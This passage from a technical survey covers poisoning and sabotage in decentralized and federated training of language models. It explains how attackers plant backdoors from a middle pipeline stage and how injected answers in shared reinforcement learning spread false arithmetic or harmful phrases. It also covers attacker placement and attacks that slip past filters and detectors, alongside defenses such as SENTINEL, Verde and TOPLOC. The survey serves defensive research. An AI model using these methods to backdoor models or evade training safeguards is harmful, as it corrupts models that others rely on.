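If 300 participants each supplied an equal share of a 260-billion-token dataset, each share would be about 867 million tokens, and the 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.05% of one participant's share. If attackers instead needed to control 0.1% of the whole dataset, as earlier research had assumed, one participant would have to poison 30% of its share.

Such a small amount is hard to find by inspection. If all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the participant supplies about 516,000 of them. An organizer who checked 1,000 of these at random would have a 38% chance of finding a poisoned one. If the dataset grew tenfold and the number of participants stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 5%.

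The effect of a poisoned document depends on how the participants train. If they average their gradients at every step, the document has the same effect as in centralized training, whoever holds it. Taking the median instead could remove the document's influence, just as it removes the influence of a rare language. Training with many local steps on each participant's own data is further from the setting that Souly and colleagues tested.

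Averaging may dilute poison that only one participant holds. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with ten participants. All of them were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. When 2% of each participant's data was poisoned, the backdoor's success rate exceeded 70%. When one participant held all the poison, which made up 10% of its data and 1% of the total, the rate was below 1%.

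Krum kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed when more than half did. Zhao and colleagues call existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against scattered poison, though their results support this only when more than half of the participants have poisoned data. This is a serious risk for runs that draw everyone's text from a common pool. If enough poison enters the pool, most honest participants will send updates that contain the backdoor, and a rule that favors the majority's updates will keep it.

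### Hostile participants in fine-tuning

Deliberate attackers did much better in the *FedGraph* tests (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Ten participants, up to four of them hostile from the first round, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models. In one task, the attackers tried to make the model give negative answers whenever a trigger appeared. Five existing attacks on a Llama model succeeded 44% to 92% of the time against plain averaging, 49% to 88% against FLAME and 47% to 91% against the geometric median. Heavy noise stopped every attack, but the model then wrote nonsense.

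FLAME failed because honest updates differed widely, while the attackers' updates resembled one another. On average, it flagged 16% of the attackers and 50% of the honest participants. Chen and colleagues' own defense, FedGraph, uses this resemblance to detect attackers. It links participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then excludes those whose pattern of links differs from the majority's. On the same task, it flagged 95.5% of the attackers and 2.3% of the honest participants, and no attack succeeded.

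The experiments provide weaker evidence about usable language models, because the trained models performed poorly. With FedGraph, the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 353, equivalent to choosing each token from 353 equally likely options. With plain averaging, it was above 255,000. Like Ergisi and colleagues' tests of PRODIGY, these experiments included no attack designed to evade the new defense.

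## What changes when there is no trusted server?

Most of the defenses described so far need a server that sees every update, applies one rule and sends everyone the same result. Without a server, each participant applies a rule to the few models it receives, and an attacker can send different models to different participants.

### How gossip averaging works

In gossip averaging, participants repeatedly move their models toward those of their neighbors, the participants they have direct links to. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write one round as

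new x_i = x_i − η × (sum of w_ij(x_i − x_j) over i's neighbors j),

where x_i is participant i's model, w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, and η sets the size of the move. Suppose A, B and C hold the numbers 0, 3 and 9. A has a link to B, and B has one to C. With weights of 1 and η = 1/3, they hold 1, 4 and 7 after one round and 2, 4 and 6 after two. All three approach 4, the average of the starting numbers, although A and C never communicate directly. In training, participants also take a step on their own data between rounds.

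Gossip can combine votes as well as models. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses it to combine rankings and measures robustness as the smallest share of corrupted votes that shifts the result by a given distance.

### Sending each neighbor a different message

An attacker that knows the honest updates can set a plain average to any value. With gossip, it can do this separately for each neighbor. For example, if the other numbers add up to 12 at one neighbor and 9 at another, the attacker can make both averages 0 by sending −12 to the first and −9 to the second.

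*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023) presents two attacks based on this idea. In the state-override attack, the attacker pushes its neighbors toward a model of its choice, and they pass it on. In the sandtrap attack, the attacker cancels out what a victim's other neighbors send, so the victim learns only from its own data, and sends harmless messages to everyone else.

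The experiments tested both attacks on handwritten digits, with eight honest participants and one attacker that could see every message. Honest participants used self-centered clipping, which is centered clipping with each participant's own model as the reference point. Without an attack, accuracy was between 63% and 87%, depending on the network and the clipping threshold. The state-override attack reduced it to 9.8%, no better than guessing. In the sandtrap tests, the victim's accuracy was 9% to 24%, while the others averaged 35% to 62%.

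### When a global minority is a local majority

Suppose three of 15 participants are attackers. The 12 honest ones start with the number 1, and the attackers always send −99. A server that takes the median of all 15 numbers gets 1.

Without a server, each participant takes the median of its own number and its neighbors' numbers. Three honest participants, P1, P2 and P3, each have four neighbors, the three attackers and an honest participant, Q. Each therefore has two 1s, its own and Q's, and three −99s from the attackers, so it adopts the median, −99.

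Q is connected only to honest participants, namely P1, P2, P3 and one of the other eight. But in the next round it sees two 1s and three −99s, so it adopts −99 too. The attackers are a fifth of the network, and they have now caused a third of its honest participants to adopt −99.

### How many attackers can a network tolerate?

Gaucher and colleagues relate the answer to a network's algebraic connectivity, μ₂, which is low when the network has a bottleneck. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network's links. Two groups of 13 participants have μ₂ = 16 if each participant is linked to everyone in their own group and to eight members of the other. With only one link between the groups, μ₂ falls to about 0.13.

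Let b be the largest number of attackers next to any honest participant, and compute μ₂ for the honest participants alone, with link weights of 1. Gaucher and colleagues proved that a guarantee based only on these two quantities requires

2b < μ₂.

A particular network may withstand more, but b and μ₂ alone cannot establish that it will.

The proof uses three equal groups, one of them hostile. With four participants per group, each participant is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of each other group. One honest group holds 0 and the other holds 1. The attackers tell the first group that they hold 0 and the second that they hold 1. The first group cannot rule out that the 1s it sees come from attackers and that all honest participants already agree on 0, in which case it must keep 0. The second group faces the same problem with the values swapped and must keep 1, so the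 two never agree.

In this example, only two of each honest participant's seven neighbors are hostile. The argument would still hold if each group had 100 members and each participant kept the same number of links to other groups, in which case two of 103 neighbors would be hostile.

If everyone has a link to everyone else, μ₂ equals the number of honest participants, so attackers must make up less than a third of the network. The practical rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose requires 4b < μ₂, which lowers that limit to a fifth. Under this rule, each participant computes the differences between its own model and its neighbors' models, and shortens the longest ones before adding them up. Repeated rounds bring honest models together, but they also give attackers more chances to shift the average. Participants can therefore end up agreeing on a model further from the honest average than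 their own models were at the start.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, reduce learning without a server to a simpler problem, averaging agreement. Honest participants start with different vectors and must end with vectors that satisfy

- final disagreement ≤ initial disagreement / 2^N
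- shift in the honest average ≤ C × initial disagreement

Disagreement is the largest distance between two honest vectors, N sets the required precision, and C measures the damage that attackers can do.

Any method that solves averaging agreement can also train a model, by bringing participants into agreement first on their gradients and then on their models. Conversely, any method that can train a model can solve averaging agreement, because if each participant's loss is its squared distance from its starting vector, the model with the lowest average loss is the average of those vectors. Limits on averaging agreement therefore apply to learning too.

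One such limit is that n must be greater than 3f if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Roughly, this is because participants can wait for only n − f messages, since attackers may never send theirs. Up to f of the messages that do arrive may be hostile, so at least n − 2f are honest, and these must outnumber the f hostile ones.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues present two methods. The first averages the most tightly clustered group of vectors and requires n ≥ 6f + 1. It was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging in their tests with similar data, although the time needed to find that group grows exponentially with the number of vectors. In the second, participants confirm with each other what each sender sent, which prevents conflicting messages, and then take a trimmed mean. This method requires only n ≥ 3f + 1 but was more than ten times slower.

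### Does removing the server help or hurt?

Raynal and colleagues argue that learning without a server is always less robust than learning with one. They dispute the opposite claim, which they attribute to several earlier papers, including two by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. With n participants, a server can limit each one's influence to 1/n, whereas a participant with four neighbors may give each of them a quarter of the weight. Connecting every participant to every other restores the 1/n limit, but the number of messages then grows with n². Attackers can still send conflicting messages to different participants. A server could also run any robust rule that participants can, with more updates to compare.

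This argument is sound if the server is honest, but people often remove the server because they don't trust it. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) note in *GISKARD* that whoever runs the server also controls the training objective, the model's design and the aggregation rule. A dishonest operator could replace the model.

The measured disadvantage also depends heavily on the network. When Raynal and colleagues linked every participant to every other and used robust rules, accuracy under a simple attack was very close to what a server achieved. The same rules failed in a ring, where each participant has two neighbors. Their main tests used two networks for which the guarantees are weak. One had nine participants with four neighbors each. If these formed a three-by-three grid with wraparound links, then μ₂ = 2 and b = 1, so the condition 2b < μ₂ does not hold. In the other network, a single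 participant connected the two halves, which is a worse bottleneck.

*From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more fundamental difference is whether participants train separately and then average, or solve one joint optimization problem from the start. Results for gossip averaging may therefore not apply to every method without a server.

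### Choosing a position in the network

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied which participants an attacker should compromise. For a given set of attackers, they calculate

exposure = (1/h) × (sum of (W + W² + … + W^T)_ik over honest i and hostile k),

where h is the number of honest participants, T is the number of rounds, and W contains the mixing weights. The entries of W^t show how strongly each participant's model affects every other participant's after t rounds. An attacker can therefore compare positions using only a map of the network, without training anything. The search adds the most useful participant one at a time, then tries swaps until none increases exposure.

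They trained digit classifiers for 30 rounds in networks of 50 participants, five of them hostile. Each participant had four to five neighbors on average. The table compares random positions with those found by the search. In the untargeted attack, all attackers pushed their models in the same direction.

| Network | Accuracy lost, random (points) | Accuracy lost, chosen (points) | Backdoor success, random (%) | Backdoor success, chosen (%) |
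|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| A few highly connected hubs | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
| Links between nearby participants | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 |

An attacker's position in the network matters most where some participants are much better connected than others. In the network with a dense core, well-chosen positions more than tripled the backdoor's success rate.

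Those participants used plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, a defense in which participants ignore models too far from their own, on networks of 20 with four attackers. When the attackers were in the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation, a backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. Moving the four attackers to better positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. A defense can therefore look strong just because its evaluators placed the attackers poorly.

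These experiments assume a fixed network that the attacker knows. Randomly reassigning neighbors during training should make a good position in the network less valuable. But an outsider who can join an open network and choose their own neighbors doesn't need to break into well-placed machines.

### Checking each other's work

The argument with three groups fails if participants sign their messages, because the honest groups can forward these messages and discover that the attackers contradicted themselves. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use signatures in a system that bans cheaters. Everyone has access to the same training data, and each step works as follows:

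1. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch determined by a public random seed, then publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
2. Participants divide the gradient into slices, and each participant combines everyone's values for one slice using centered clipping.
3. They jointly draw a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects several validators and a participant for each to check.
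4. Each validator recomputes that participant's gradient instead of contributing its own to the next step.

If a validator reports a mismatch, every participant repeats the calculation. They ban the accused participant if its gradient was wrong, or the validator if the gradient was correct. A participant can also remove another for breaking the protocol, such as by refusing to send data, but must then leave too. This stops one attacker from expelling many honest participants.

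Suppose nine of 20 participants are attackers, there are two checks per step, and hostile validators protect each other. An attacker that cheats at every step has about a 6% chance of being caught at each step and a 95% chance of being caught within 50 steps. Cheating less often delays detection but also does less damage. Centered clipping limits the harm until the attacker is caught.

The method works as long as fewer than half of the participants are hostile. Each participant sends and receives on the order of d + n² data, where d is the number of model parameters and n is the number of participants, compared with d for efficient averaging without protection. With 300 participants, n² is 90,000, which is negligible for a model with billions of parameters. Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on pretraining a language model, ALBERT-large, with almost half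 of the participants hostile.

Recomputation is harder in today's open runs. A recomputed gradient must match the fingerprint exactly, but different processors can round the same calculation differently. If participants train for 500 local steps between exchanges, a full check means repeating all 500.

### Small random committees

The *GISKARD* protocol computes a coordinate-wise median without a server and without revealing individual updates. To find the median of a parameter between −1 and 1, it first counts how many participants have a value of at most 0. If more than half do, it next counts how many have a value of at most −0.5, and otherwise how many have a value of at most 0.5. Ten counts narrow the range to about 0.002. Each participant must answer yes or no, so a hostile identity can change a count by only one.

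Randomly chosen committees count the answers. Participants split each answer into encrypted shares, which committee members can add up without learning who answered what. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a final committee, which adds a little noise for privacy and announces the next question.

Each committee works correctly if fewer than a quarter of its members are hostile. When 10% of a large population is hostile, a random committee of 100 breaks this limit about once in 76,000 draws. When 20% is hostile, it does so 13% of the time, so committees must be much larger. The protocol can tolerate a population that is just under a quarter hostile, but the required committee size rises steeply near that limit.

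Touat and colleagues calculated the worst-case communication for one participant in a network of a million when computing the median of a single parameter. If 5% of participants are hostile, it is 146 gigabytes, compared with 45.3 terabytes when a single committee does all the work. It rises to 1.99 terabytes if 10% are hostile and 3.09 petabytes if 20% are. Communication also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Even with only 1,000 participants, 10% of them hostile, each parameter requires 392 gigabytes per participant, so a small classifier with 50,000 parameters would need about 20 petabytes per participant in every round. The protocol therefore requires far too much communication for training neural networks, let alone language models.

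Like the median, it also performs worse when participants' data differ more. In simulations of the attack from *Fall of Empires*, with 25 attackers among 100 participants, the median reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits when the data differed moderately, but 18% when they differed greatly.

### What if new identities are free?

All of these limits count identities. The table shows how many hostile identities would exceed each guarantee if there were 1,000 honest participants.

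| Method | Hostile share tolerated | Identities that exceed the limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, clustering | under 1/6 | 200 | exponential search |
| Gaucher and colleagues, everyone linked | under 1/5 | 250 | full models sent over every link |
| Touat and colleagues | under 1/4 | 334 | at least gigabytes per parameter |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, confirmed messages | under 1/3 | 500 | over 10 times slower |
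| Gorbunov and colleagues | under 1/2 | 1,000 | repeated gradient calculations |

In sparse networks, far fewer may be enough, because an attacker only needs to outnumber the honest neighbors of a few participants.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that participants can verify who sent each message. This prevents impersonation, but one party can still register many valid keys unless something limits registration. *GISKARD* also relies on registered keys and fills its committees by drawing identities at random, so a party with many keys gets many seats. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the draw. An attacker who could wait until after the draw and then bribe or break into the final committee would need only a quarter of its members.

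Bans depend even more directly on how hard it is to join. If a banned attacker can return immediately under a new name, it can cheat under each new identity until that identity is caught. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore add a heuristic for admitting newcomers during training, to resist attackers with limited computing power.

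## What changes when the model is split up or only text is shared?

The rules described so far combine several versions of the same thing, such as 20 updates to the same parameters. In a pipeline, participants also pass each other activations, which go straight into the next computation without being averaged. In shared reinforcement learning, participants exchange written answers, which can't be averaged either.

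### Why robust rules do not protect a pipeline

Suppose four participants each hold four layers of a 16-layer model. When the second sends its activations to the third, no other participant has computed the same values, so the third has nothing to take a median of. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) call this a "lack of comparable values" in *Position*. The third participant also can't check the activations by recomputing them, because it doesn't have the layers that produced them, so it can only use them and pass on the result.

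Running several copies of the pipeline does not solve the problem. If eight participants hold the same layers, they process different texts, so their activations should differ. A median of those activations would represent none of the texts and would be useless to the next stage. The eight copies must also average the changes to their shared parameters, and a robust rule such as Krum or a median can replace that average. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) treats protecting the activations and protecting the parameter changes as separate problems that need separate defenses.

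False activations can spread further than false gradients. They corrupt every later stage in the forward pass and then every stage's gradients in the backward pass, whereas false gradients reach only the earlier stages.

Open projects already train models this way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes pipeline-parallel decentralized training as "now well established" and cites a public run.

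### Crude sabotage

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models split across six machines, one of them controlled by an attacker. They assumed the first and last machines were honest, because those hold the training data. The attacker either flipped the sign of every activation it sent forward or replaced the gradients it sent back with random noise.

Lu and colleagues tried both attacks on two models and three datasets. Without an attack, perplexity was between 23 and 53. At an attack rate of 0.7, it rose in all 12 tests and exceeded 200 in 11. At a rate of 0.3, the attacked model did better than the clean one in seven of the 12 tests. They suggest that the clean models had overfitted after long training. If so, the clean results are a weak baseline, and the harm from occasional attacks is hard to judge.

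Under their defense, each participant also holds a copy of the previous participant's layers and uses it to recompute that participant's output. An attacker could try to pass this check by inventing an input that matches its false output, so each participant also sends its output two stages ahead for comparison. If a check fails, a trusted server skips the two suspected machines, and training continues without their layers for that step.

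Lu and colleagues argue that this detects every false value, but they assume that the attacker controls only one stage. An attacker that also controlled the next stage could accept the false activations there without raising an alarm. Dolatabadi and colleagues also estimate that duplication halves the speed of training, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their comparison.

### A backdoor from one stage

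Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor, even though it sees neither the text that goes in nor the text that comes out. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on financial conversations and split it into four equal stages, with the attacker holding the second. The attacker prepared a harmful change to its own layers in advance and added it gradually during training.

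The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. With the trigger, the share of safe replies fell from 80% to 6%. The starting figure was only 80% because ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the model's safety somewhat. The attack barely changed the loss on the financial task.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. When they made the whole change at the start instead, the loss jumped visibly and the later safety training erased the backdoor.

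These results come from one small model, one dataset and one position in the pipeline. The attacker also needs to know the starting model and how the organizer split it, both of which would be hard to hide in an open run.

A more important limit is that only one participant held each stage. In a run with eight copies of each stage, averaging parameters with the other seven would dilute the attacker's change, and a robust aggregation rule might discard it. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this case. Duplicated computation should also expose the attack if the neighbor updates its copy of the layers independently, because that copy would lack the harmful change and produce different activations.

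### How SENTINEL detects sabotage

Dolatabadi and colleagues wanted a check that does not repeat the work. Their system, SENTINEL, places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages and routes all activations and gradients through them. At each step, a verifier does the following:

1. It compares each participant's activations with a running average for that stage.
2. It flags any participant whose distance from the average is unusual.
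3. If the participant passes, the verifier uses its activations to update the average.

The running average is calculated like momentum, but each step adds the average activations from all copies of the stage. The weight on past steps, β, is 0.9. Verifiers keep a similar average for gradients, with β = 0.8. A single step's average is a poor reference because each batch contains different text. When Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0, so that the reference was a single step's average, 77% of the participants SENTINEL flagged in one test were honest.

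SENTINEL measures distance in four ways because different attacks leave different traces. It uses the average absolute difference, the squared difference after standardizing both sets of values, the share of values with the opposite sign, and a comparison of the two distributions. It flags a participant if the result on any one of these measures is unusual.

The threshold for "unusual" adapts as training proceeds. The verifier sorts the recent distances, finds their quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃, and flags a new distance D if

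|D − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

Suppose the quartiles are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. With k = 1.5, the verifier flags any distance of at most 0.8 or at least 1.4. The system adjusts k to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

False activations from stage 3 can make honest participants at stages 4, 5 and 6 look malicious. The verifier that first flags a participant therefore notifies the later verifiers, which attribute any further anomalies in that batch to the earlier stage. During the backward pass, verifiers replace the affected gradients with stored running averages, so training continues without alerting the attacker.

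SENTINEL immediately bans a participant for a very large deviation. Otherwise, it bans them after five violations, and 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one violation.

### How well SENTINEL works

In the main tests, 128 participants trained a 600-million-parameter language model, with eight participants at each of 16 stages. Two of the eight at each stage were hostile. The table shows some of the results. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged participants that were hostile) with recall (the share of hostile participants that SENTINEL caught). An F1 of 100% means SENTINEL caught every hostile participant and flagged no honest ones.

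| Attack | F1 (%) | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100 | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations with subtle noise | 100 | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Activations with added random noise | 88 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 88 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
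| Gradients with 10% of signs flipped | 0 | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The subtle noise is modeled on the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model. The attacks it missed entirely did limited damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that if fewer than half of the participants at each stage are hostile, attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to that threshold.

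SENTINEL's F1 scores fell below 90% in the paper's harder tests, although the introduction reports scores consistently above 90%. When three of eight participants at each stage used a mixture of attacks, F1 was between 87% and 90% on three datasets. In the largest test, with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 participants, F1 was 80% because SENTINEL missed 31% of the attackers, but the final loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and attackers who sent old activations, most of the flagged participants were honest.

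SENTINEL also requires honest verifiers and honest participants at the first and last stages. Only honest participants may take part in the warm-up, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. An organizer could probably provide all this, since verifiers need no graphics processor. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a participant's machine.

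It is harder to ensure that attackers are a minority at every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues placed exactly two attackers in each group of eight, but an organizer cannot do this without knowing who the attackers are. If 32 of 128 participants are hostile and the organizer randomly assigns everyone to 16 stages of eight, the chance that attackers make up at least half of one or more stages is over 80%.

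Larger stages reduce this risk. The paper gives a condition under which random assignment leaves an honest majority at every stage with probability at least 1 − ε:

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)),

where b is the number of attackers, p the number of stages and d the number of participants per stage. For 16 stages of eight and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition offers no guarantee at all. With 100 participants per stage, it allows a hostile share of about 31%.

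Coordination among attackers also makes them harder to detect. In the main tests, only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. In a separate test, SENTINEL remained effective until about 60% of them acted together. Above that level, it flagged many more honest participants.

### Would SENTINEL catch the backdoor?

The tests of SENTINEL provide little evidence about how it would handle Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues studied attacks meant to disrupt training and list backdoors among the threats that remain. They found that the attacks SENTINEL misses do little harm, but they measured harm by the model's loss on ordinary text. The backdoor leaves this loss almost unchanged, so it could be harmful and still appear weak by this measure.

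There are also reasons to expect SENTINEL to miss the attack. Ordinary training text doesn't contain the trigger, so the verifier would never check the activations that produce harmful replies. It might detect a side effect on ordinary text, but the attacker adds its change slowly, and both the running average and the threshold adapt to slow changes. With only one participant per stage, as in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the running average would come entirely from the attacker.

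Dolatabadi and colleagues tested an attacker that tracked the same running average and drifted away from it toward a chosen target. SENTINEL detected this attack perfectly. Without SENTINEL, the attack roughly doubled the loss, so it was still sabotage.

Gensyn, where several of the backdoor's designers work, warns in its summary *Backdoor in the Middle* that learning-based verification "may not provide any security". That is plausible but unproven, because Ersoy and colleagues didn't test their attack against SENTINEL or any other detector. Gensyn also develops a rival approach, which verifies work by repeating it.

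### One reward for a whole answer

In the simplest form of shared reinforcement learning, attackers can only write answers, but honest participants train on those answers as if their own models had written them. More complex forms may also let attackers falsify gradients, but not activations.

The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with those of a group of answers to the same question, which one or several participants may have written. It calculates

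advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training applies a single advantage to the whole answer, making every token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The scoring program typically checks only the format and the final result, so an answer with a harmful sentence in the middle can still get the full score. Training then reinforces the harmful sentence along with the correct reasoning.

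Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker. If the attacker's answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the honest ones are wrong and get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the attacker's answers then has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, that advantage falls to 0.58. Attackers therefore have the most influence early in training or on hard questions, when few honest answers are correct.

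Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four participants, one of them hostile, who trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on school mathematics and programming. The attacker pursued four aims in separate experiments:

- adding an irrelevant phrase to the reasoning
- teaching the model that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5
- making programs load a software library that the attacker could control
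- making correct answers needlessly long, which raises the cost of running the model

The phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers within 40 rounds of training. The false arithmetic reached about 90%. The library reached just over 50%, partly because many programs didn't need its functions. The fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers. Similar attacks worked on 3-billion-parameter models, though most took longer.

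Keeping the official solutions secret didn't protect against the attack. In two further experiments, the attacker generated several answers to each question, treated the most common result as correct, and did about as well as before.

How many attackers are needed depends on how the work is divided. If each participant contributes a few answers to every question, honest answers compete with hostile ones, and the phrase attack failed when the hostile share was very low. An attacker who is given its own set of questions controls every answer to them, and in that setup the false-arithmetic attack lost little strength as the hostile share fell.

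### What the two filters stopped

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, each participant runs incoming answers through its own model and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. The check takes one pass per answer, but it works only if everyone has the same model. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judges each answer and sets the reward to zero if it finds anything wrong, malicious or irrelevant.

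| Attack | Result without a defense | Token-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | nearly 100% | stopped | stopped |
| False arithmetic | about 90% | not stopped | faded after about 50 rounds |
| Attacker's library | over 50% | stopped | stopped |
| Overlong answers | length more than doubled | not stopped | not stopped |

The token-probability check missed the false arithmetic because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Training the model on such answers makes "5" even more likely.

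Overlong answers got past both defenses because the shared model had generated every token and the answers contained no errors for the judge to find. The attacker had the model write many answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. A length limit would reduce the damage, but it would have to suit each task, since hard problems can require long answers.

The judge accepted only 1.5% of a sample of false-arithmetic answers and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of high-quality honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase.

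These attackers didn't know about the defenses. Blagoev and colleagues note that an informed attacker might add text that manipulates the judge, and leave such attacks to future work.

### Checking work by repeating it

Filters look for signs of an attack, whereas recomputation checks whether a participant did the assigned calculation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, also from Gensyn, present a way to do this without a trusted machine that can repeat the whole job. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong:

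1. The providers send fingerprints of their models at several points during training, and the referee finds the first point where they differ.
2. The providers repeat the training just before that point with more frequent fingerprints, until they have identified a single training step.
3. They send fingerprints of each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
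4. If the providers agree on that operation's inputs but not its output, the referee performs the operation itself and rejects whoever got it wrong.

The referee therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If providers save 20 fingerprints at each level of detail, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to resolve a dispute.

Honest providers' fingerprints can differ because of rounding, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' system. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that uses the same order of operations on all supported hardware.

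This uniformity slows the work. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on one processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer, so using two providers would take about 4.5 times as much total processor time as ordinary fine-tuning. Cryptographic proofs don't need a second provider, but they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify.

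Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one of the chosen providers is honest. This is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority, but an attacker with Sybil identities can still get around it. If the attacker secretly runs all the chosen providers, it can have them return the same false result, and no dispute arises. If an attacker controls 20% of a large pool, two randomly chosen providers will both be under its control 4% of the time. If it controls half the pool, this rises to 25%.

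A correct result also means only that the provider ran the specified program on the specified data, which may already be poisoned.

In principle, recomputation could catch a pipeline participant that changes its own layers, because the change is not part of the assigned calculation. However, RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one processor per provider, so it does not yet cover models split across several machines.

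### Fingerprints in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 avoided most of this overhead by using trusted machines to check the answers outsiders wrote and to train the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025).

The main check is a fingerprinting method called TOPLOC. As a participant's model generates an answer, the software records a compact fingerprint of its final activations every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the participant's model must generate them one by one.

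Creating the fingerprints slowed participants by about 1%. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a 10,000-token answer needs about 81 kilobytes. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

A valid fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A participant could write an answer with a smaller, cheaper model and then run it through the right one to obtain the fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added other checks:

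- The probabilities of the chosen tokens must follow the pattern expected when the right model does the writing. Text from a smaller model produces an extra cluster of very unlikely tokens.
- An answer must either reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%. This prevents participants from saving money by cutting answers short.
- A formula based on the participant's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which questions it must answer.

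The last check would make Blagoev and colleagues' false-arithmetic attack harder, because the attacker had to choose questions involving 2 + 2 or 2 × 2. But someone with many addresses would receive many sets of questions and could answer only the useful ones. The check on token probabilities might miss a short harmful phrase, because a few unlikely tokens would hardly change the pattern in a long answer. The stricter rule that every token must be among the 50 most likely stopped such phrases.

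None of these checks prevents a participant from generating many answers with the right model and submitting the one it prefers, which is how the overlong answers got through. Jaghouar and colleagues' training recipe includes rewards based on length, which could limit the attack that uses overlong answers.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a more general solution, in which everyone uses reproducible arithmetic and the random numbers that determine each answer are public. A validator could then confirm that the participant submitted the one answer those numbers produce. Blagoev and colleagues did not build this system, and its overhead would be much higher than TOPLOC's 1%. In Arun and colleagues' tests, RepOps nearly doubled the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to process text.

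## Can identity checks and similarity tests stop Sybil attacks?

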